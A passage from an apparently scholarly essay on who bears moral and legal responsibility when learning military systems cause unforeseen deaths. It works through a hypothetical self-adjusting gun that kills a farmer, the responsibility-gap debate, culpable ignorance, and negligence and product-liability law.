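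The limits ruled out weapons with no human in the loop, but they still allowed Claude to be used in Maven, where people approved the targets. A maker who excludes only full autonomy still allows a system in which an officer has 43 seconds for each decision. If that worries her, the contract has to specify how much time and independent information the approver will have.

### If someone else would build it anyway

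The Pentagon's quick switch to other suppliers seems to support an old argument, that refusing to build something is pointless because someone else will do it. The argument can be right about how much harm a maker adds, which is:

harm added = harm if she builds it − (chance that someone replaces her × harm if the replacement builds it)

Suppose her detector would cause ten wrongful arrests a year for five years, or 50 in all. If she refuses to build it, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will deliver an equally accurate detector one year later. The expected number of wrongful arrests without her is 0.9 × 40 = 36, so building it adds 14 rather than 50. If the rival's detector would cause 15 wrongful arrests a year, the expected number without her is 0.9 × 60 = 54, and building hers prevents about four. Galliott's warning about less reputable manufacturers depends on cases like this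 one, where the rival's detector would cause more wrongful arrests than hers.

The result depends heavily on estimates that a maker has an interest in getting wrong. If she wants the contract, she will find it convenient to believe that someone worse would certainly replace her. Her refusal might also delay the project, make it more expensive or encourage others to refuse. Replacing Anthropic took time even though it had several capable rivals. When Trump ordered agencies to drop the company, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and the military went on using Claude in the war with Iran.

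An engineer may be complicit, meaning that she shares responsibility for a wrong that other people carry out, even if her work adds little to the harm. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and work faster. If only results count, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what they fail to prevent others from doing.

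Christopher Kutz makes a related argument in *Complicity* (2000). He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, no crew member would bear any responsibility. Kutz holds instead that people who knowingly join in a common project share responsibility for what the group does. The same problem arises when five companies could each build the same unjust system. Whichever one builds it can say that the others would have done so, but the system exists because that company chose to build it.

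Someone who judges acts by their results may reply that this is only concern for one's own moral purity. If George could slow the research by taking the job, other people might die because he refused it. The reply is strong when a maker would build something safer and the system has a legitimate main use, but much weaker when the main use is itself wrong. In Xinjiang, an engineer who improved the software would have been helping with unjust detentions, no matter who else had applied for the job.

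When a system's main use is legitimate, a maker who argues that someone else would build it anyway should be able to name what she would do differently from that person. Otherwise, her taking the job changes only who gets paid for it. She might set a higher threshold, keep a log of errors or refuse to connect the score to a weapon. She also needs some assurance that the buyer will keep those features after delivery.

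## Who answers for harm the maker did not foresee

A system may kill someone in a way its maker never imagined, even if she tested it and chose her customer carefully. Some philosophers argue that if the system learned the fatal behaviour in use, nobody may be responsible for the death.

Suppose an army buys a gun that guards a fuel depot against truck bombs. Its software scores every approaching vehicle, fires if the score passes a threshold, and adjusts its scoring after each confirmed attack. Clara, the lead engineer, has tested it on 30,000 harmless vehicles without a mistake, so the manual gives its rate of wrongful firing as less than one in 10,000. Colonel Dunn installs it beside a road that 50 civilian vehicles use each day and plans to keep it there for 40 days. At the rate in the manual, the chance of it firing on at least one of those 2,000 vehicles could be as high as 18 percent.

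In the third week, three bombers attack in lorries with green tarpaulins. The gun stops all three and learns to treat a green tarpaulin as a strong sign of danger. The next morning it fires on a farmer's lorry with a green tarpaulin and kills the farmer. Clara had never tested the gun after several similar attacks in a row. She had foreseen this kind of error and measured how often it occurred, but that rate no longer applied, and she could not have foreseen this particular case.

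### The argument that nobody is responsible

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). With an ordinary machine, Matthias writes, the manual settles who is responsible. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. By telling the user what the machine will do, the manual passes control of it from the maker to the user. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning in use. The argument has three premises, the last of which he leaves largely unstated:

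- A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose differently.
- Nobody has that much control over the particular actions of a machine that keeps learning in use.
- The machine cannot be responsible either.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait. In a footnote, Matthias considers whether statistical prediction would be enough, but rejects the idea because a statistic does not guarantee that no error will occur.

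Matthias is right that Clara did not choose whether the gun would kill this farmer, but he passes too quickly over how often such mistakes would happen. She chose to sell a gun that would sometimes kill the wrong person, and she can answer for that choice. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. His gap concerns responsibility for a particular event, and it can exist even if someone is responsible for the decision to release the machine.

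Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war and adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow thinks soldiers owe their enemies at least this much respect, and that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and he rules out each person who might be responsible.

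Sparrow argues that an autonomous weapon's programmers are responsible only if they were negligent. If they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong target, whoever deploys it takes on that risk. If the weapon really makes its own choices, holding the programmers responsible would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Blaming the commander is also unfair, because her orders do not determine what the weapon does. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would move people to sympathy, and then its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Matthias, by contrast, thinks that society cannot realistically give up learning machines.

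Sparrow's argument assumes a highly autonomous aircraft, one that has something like beliefs and values and acts for reasons. He accepts that a weapon which is merely hard to predict may be similar enough to long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land off target, for the commander who ordered its use to be responsible. Clara's gun changed the weight it gives to tarpaulins, but it does not act for reasons. Colonel Dunn may therefore be responsible on Sparrow's account, although nobody is on Matthias's.

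*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a review of the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems, separates easy cases, in which someone uses the system as a tool for a crime, from hard cases, in which the system does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. A responsibility gap can arise only in hard cases. The Minab strike and the Patriot shootdowns hardly qualify, since people had left known faults uncorrected.

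### When not knowing is itself a fault

Whether the farmer's death is a hard case depends on why Clara did not know how the gun would react to three similar attacks. In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them instead of paying for an inspection, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. He sincerely believes the ship is sound, but it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had.

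Philosophers disagree about what makes ignorance culpable. Goetze (2022) contrasts two accounts in *Mind the Gap*. Michael Zimmerman holds that a person is to blame for what she does in ignorance only if her ignorance came from an earlier act that she knew was wrong. George Sher thinks she can be to blame without ever having been aware of doing wrong, if her ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make her who she is.

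Suppose a colleague suggested testing the gun after a run of similar attacks, and Clara refused in order to meet a deadline, knowing she shouldn't. Both philosophers could blame her. Suppose instead that the idea never occurred to her, because she is overconfident and rarely imagines her systems failing. Sher can still blame her. Zimmerman has to find an earlier point at which she knowingly did wrong, perhaps by skipping a course on testing. If she skipped it because she honestly thought it useless, he has to look further back and may not find one.

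In 2005, the philosopher Manuel Vargas raised another difficulty with tracing blame backwards. Even if Clara knew at 22 that she shouldn't skip the course, she could hardly have foreseen that skipping it would contribute to a farmer's death 20 years later. The further back the fault lies, the harder it is to say that she risked this kind of harm.

It is more practical to ask what someone in Clara's position could reasonably have been expected to find out. She knew that the gun might fire on harmless vehicles and that every attack changed its scoring, so she knew what to test. Her ignorance of the new error rate was a fault if a simulator could have revealed the problem in an afternoon, but not if the problem appeared in only one sequence of attacks in ten million. When a maker foresaw the kind of error but not the instance, any blame for ignorance will usually be for not knowing how often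 such errors would occur.

Clifford added that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. By the same reasoning, two engineers who skip the same test are equally to blame even if only one of their guns kills anyone. Most people are harsher on the engineer whose gun killed someone, and she is the one the victim's family can sue.

### How much control responsibility requires

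Suppose no reasonable test would have revealed the fault. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that nobody has enough control to be responsible. He argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. Colonel Dunn could have spared the farmer by closing the road or leaving the gun in its crate.

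However, Colonel Dunn had more control over preventing a death than over causing one, since withholding the gun would have guaranteed that it killed nobody, while installing it made a wrongful death only somewhat more likely. Clara and the official who paid for the gun could also have prevented the death, by refusing to sell or buy it. Colonel Dunn differs from them mainly because she knew the road and could have changed her mind on any day of those three weeks. A warning that the gun's scoring had shifted would have given her more control, but Clara decided whether to include one.

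Oimann worries that accounts like Himmelreich's may end up blaming a commander merely for her position. Commanders train their human subordinates, but other people largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves. It is also hard to say how much a commander should know about the weapon's software.

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that lack of control need not create a responsibility gap, because a person can be responsible for events she set in motion even if she can no longer control them. In their example, a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not steer, but he knew the risk and chose to drive, so they think few people would excuse him. A commander likewise cannot know when or where an autonomous weapon will kill a civilian, but she knows, or should know, that it might. They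 accept that a gap may remain where the consequences really are unforeseeable.

The example shows that losing control does not excuse someone who took an unreasonable risk. It is less clear that taking a known risk is enough to make someone responsible, by which Lauwaert and Oimann mean a fitting candidate for punishment. Every driver knows that a child may run into the road, yet few people would want to punish a careful driver who hits one. Their driver would seem much less guilty if he had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had cleared him to drive. Colonel Dunn's case also depends on whether protecting the depot justified a risk of up to 18 percent, and whether she could have reduced it, for instance by closing the road at night.

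They also argue that a responsibility gap would not necessarily be a moral problem. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent the harm from happening again, and an engineer may achieve that by fixing the software. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which a funeral can also do. Fixing the software is a good answer where it works, but the farmer's family would not learn from a funeral who made the decision or why, and Sparrow thinks they are owed both.

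### Responsibility that people share or take on

Miller (2025) argues that officials and commanders who deploy a weapon they knew or should have known was unpredictable are still responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. He holds that collective responsibility belongs to individuals jointly, so each answers for their own contribution and shares responsibility for the outcome. Oimann makes the compatible point that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide, so nobody's share shrinks because more people were involved.

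On this view, Clara and Colonel Dunn are both responsible for the farmer's death, but it is not obvious what makes their responsibility joint. Miller defines a joint action as one in which the participants pursue an end that each has only because the others have it too. In his example, an analyst and a drone operator share the aim of killing a man if, and only if, they know he is planting a bomb. Clara and the colonel shared the aim of protecting a depot, and the farmer's death was a side effect. To hold them responsible for it, Miller has to rely on what each knew or should have known.

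His practical suggestions are useful either way. One is to freeze a weapon's software during a mission, which would probably have saved the farmer. Another is to create institutional roles whose holders must answer for particular outcomes.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility beforehand for whatever the machines do. They deny that responsibility has to come from control. If the defence minister had accepted responsibility for Colonel Dunn's gun in this way, the minister would answer for the harm to the farmer.

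A signature can create duties, as when someone guarantees a loan, but it is harder to see how it could create guilt. An innocent person who offers to serve a stranger's prison sentence does not become guilty of the stranger's crime. The proposal might still improve decisions, since a minister who expects to lose office over the first wrongful death has a strong reason to ask difficult questions before signing. But it would only have that effect if the penalties were severe, and then few people would volunteer to sign.

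Goetze accepts that nobody may be blameworthy, but argues that people can owe something even when they are not to blame. When a small child angrily pours gravy over a cousin at dinner, people expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, although the parents did nothing wrong. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility and traces it to "moral entanglement", a connection that makes it unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Engineers are entangled with a learning system because they choose its training data, define its rewards and decide when its training is finished. Clara therefore owes the farmer's family an apology, an explanation and perhaps compensation. She should also repair the gun, or perhaps stop working for the military.

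This requires more of makers than simply judging them not to blame would. One weakness is that the duty grows with the importance of the connection to a person's identity, and parenthood is usually important in this way. An engineer who thinks of her work as just a job would then owe the family less than one who takes pride in it, which seems the wrong way round. Goetze also appeals to the engineer's professional role, which is a better basis because she has that role however she feels about it.

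Others accept that nobody is responsible for some of these harms and see no moral problem in that. Oimann describes Sebastian Köhler's comparison with trained animals such as police dogs. If a dog injures someone even though the people using it met all their duties of care, the injury is an accident. A related argument compares weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand agreed conditions, and if a once-a-century storm destroys it, there may be nobody to blame. This comparison works less well for Clara's gun, because people who cross a bridge benefit from not having to pay for a stronger one, while the farmer had no say in how many wrongly killed drivers the army would tolerate.

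Bereaved families may not accept that a death was an accident. John Danaher argued in 2016 that people who suffer a serious wrong tend to look for someone to punish, and that robots may leave them without a fitting target, which he called a "retribution gap". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that having no one to punish may be part of why many people find military robots odious. Oimann uses Danaher's point to argue against schemes that only compensate victims, since money does not satisfy a wish for retribution.

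People can want to punish someone even when no one deserves it. That wish makes a scapegoat more likely, perhaps the sergeant who turned on the gun that morning, because people easily blame the operator when a machine fails.

### What the law expects people to foresee

Courts have to decide who pays even though philosophers disagree. In negligence, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the type of harm was foreseeable. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), oil leaked from a ship into Sydney Harbour, and welding sparks set it alight. The Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australia, ruled that the ship's charterers did not have to pay for the burnt wharf, because they could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a paraffin lamp fell into an unguarded manhole and caused an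 explosion that burned a boy. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

Courts therefore ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the particular incident was not. Clara knew that the gun might fire on a harmless vehicle, and a court would be unlikely to ask whether she foresaw green tarpaulins. Her company's lawyers could try to define the kind of harm more narrowly, as an error caused by learning from several similar attacks. The case might depend on which description the judge accepted.

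The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that testing the gun after runs of similar attacks would have cost $20,000, and that skipping the test left a 2 percent chance of a death that a court would value at $5 million. The expected loss, P times L, is $100,000, which is more than the test would have cost, so Clara should have run it. The formula requires a probability that a careful engineer could have estimated at the time, so it cannot be used where nobody could have suspected the risk.

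Product liability may not require fault. Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a claimant must generally show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive expressly counts software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A maker can escape liability by proving that existing scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is much harder than proving that Clara did not think of it. Countries may restrict this defence.

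The directive covers only some kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of property or data. Someone whom police wrongly stop and search because of a risk score may have no claim under it. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims about AI easier to prove.

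American law is less settled. For design defects, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to a negligence test. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, treating its app as a product where the claims concerned the app's design. That September, two senators introduced a bill to create a federal product liability claim for AI systems.

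California has legislated against one version of the responsibility gap. Since January 2026, state law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable, so a maker can argue that she could not have known.

Makers of military equipment have more protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court set three conditions under which a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the contractor must have warned the government of any dangers known to it but not to the government. Because the duty to warn covers only known dangers, a contractor that never ran a test that might have revealed a danger has nothing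 to disclose, so the rule can protect culpable ignorance.

In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of Iran Air 655 victims against the United States and companies involved in building Aegis. The court reasoned that the law imposes no duty of reasonable care towards people the military attacks in combat, even by mistake. Courts have since disagreed about how far contractors' protection extends beyond designs the military approved.

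Command responsibility, as defined in the statute of the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a broad standard for a criminal court, since most international crimes require intent and knowledge. But the rule applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, and Oimann reports the objection that a weapon cannot commit one because it does not act consciously. Prosecutors would probably have to charge Colonel Dunn over her own decision to use the gun and prove more than carelessness. In 2016 Crootof proposed "war torts" for such cases, which would make a state pay for serious violations even if no court convicted anyone.

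### Verdicts on the farmer's death

The verdicts below assume that no reasonable test would have revealed the gun's fault, that Clara described the gun's known limits accurately, and that Colonel Dunn understood them.

| View | What it denies | Who answers for the death |
|---|---|---|
| Learning machines leave a gap | Nothing, since this is the original argument | Nobody |
| Autonomous weapons leave a gap | That anyone can justly use such weapons | Colonel Dunn if the gun is merely unpredictable, nobody if it makes its own choices |
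| Commanders keep control | That nobody has enough control | Colonel Dunn |
| Knowing the risk is enough | That responsibility requires control after the decision | Colonel Dunn, and possibly Clara |
| Responsibility is joint | That unpredictability removes responsibility | Colonel Dunn, Clara and the officials, if they knew how unpredictable it was |
| Someone accepts responsibility in advance | That responsibility must come from control | Whoever signed |
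| Responsibility is vicarious | That people owe nothing unless they are to blame | Clara, Colonel Dunn and the officials must make amends, but nobody is to blame |
| Some harms are accidents | That the lack of a responsible person is a moral problem | Nobody, if everyone took due care |

If an afternoon in the simulator would have revealed the fault, most of the disagreement about Clara disappears. Sparrow holds negligent designers responsible, and Matthias can no longer say that she had no way of knowing. A civil court could find her company negligent. But if she had built the gun to American military specifications, the company might escape liability partly because she never ran the test. Colonel Dunn's position hardly changes, since she relied on a test result she could not check.

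The verdicts also change if Clara knew about the fault and disclosed it. Sparrow would then pass responsibility to whoever still deployed the gun. That is fair only if Colonel Dunn could learn what she needed to know from the warning. "After several similar attacks, the gun may fire on any vehicle that looks like the attackers'" would have given her a reason to close the road or switch the gun off that morning, but "The system adapts after attacks" would not have.
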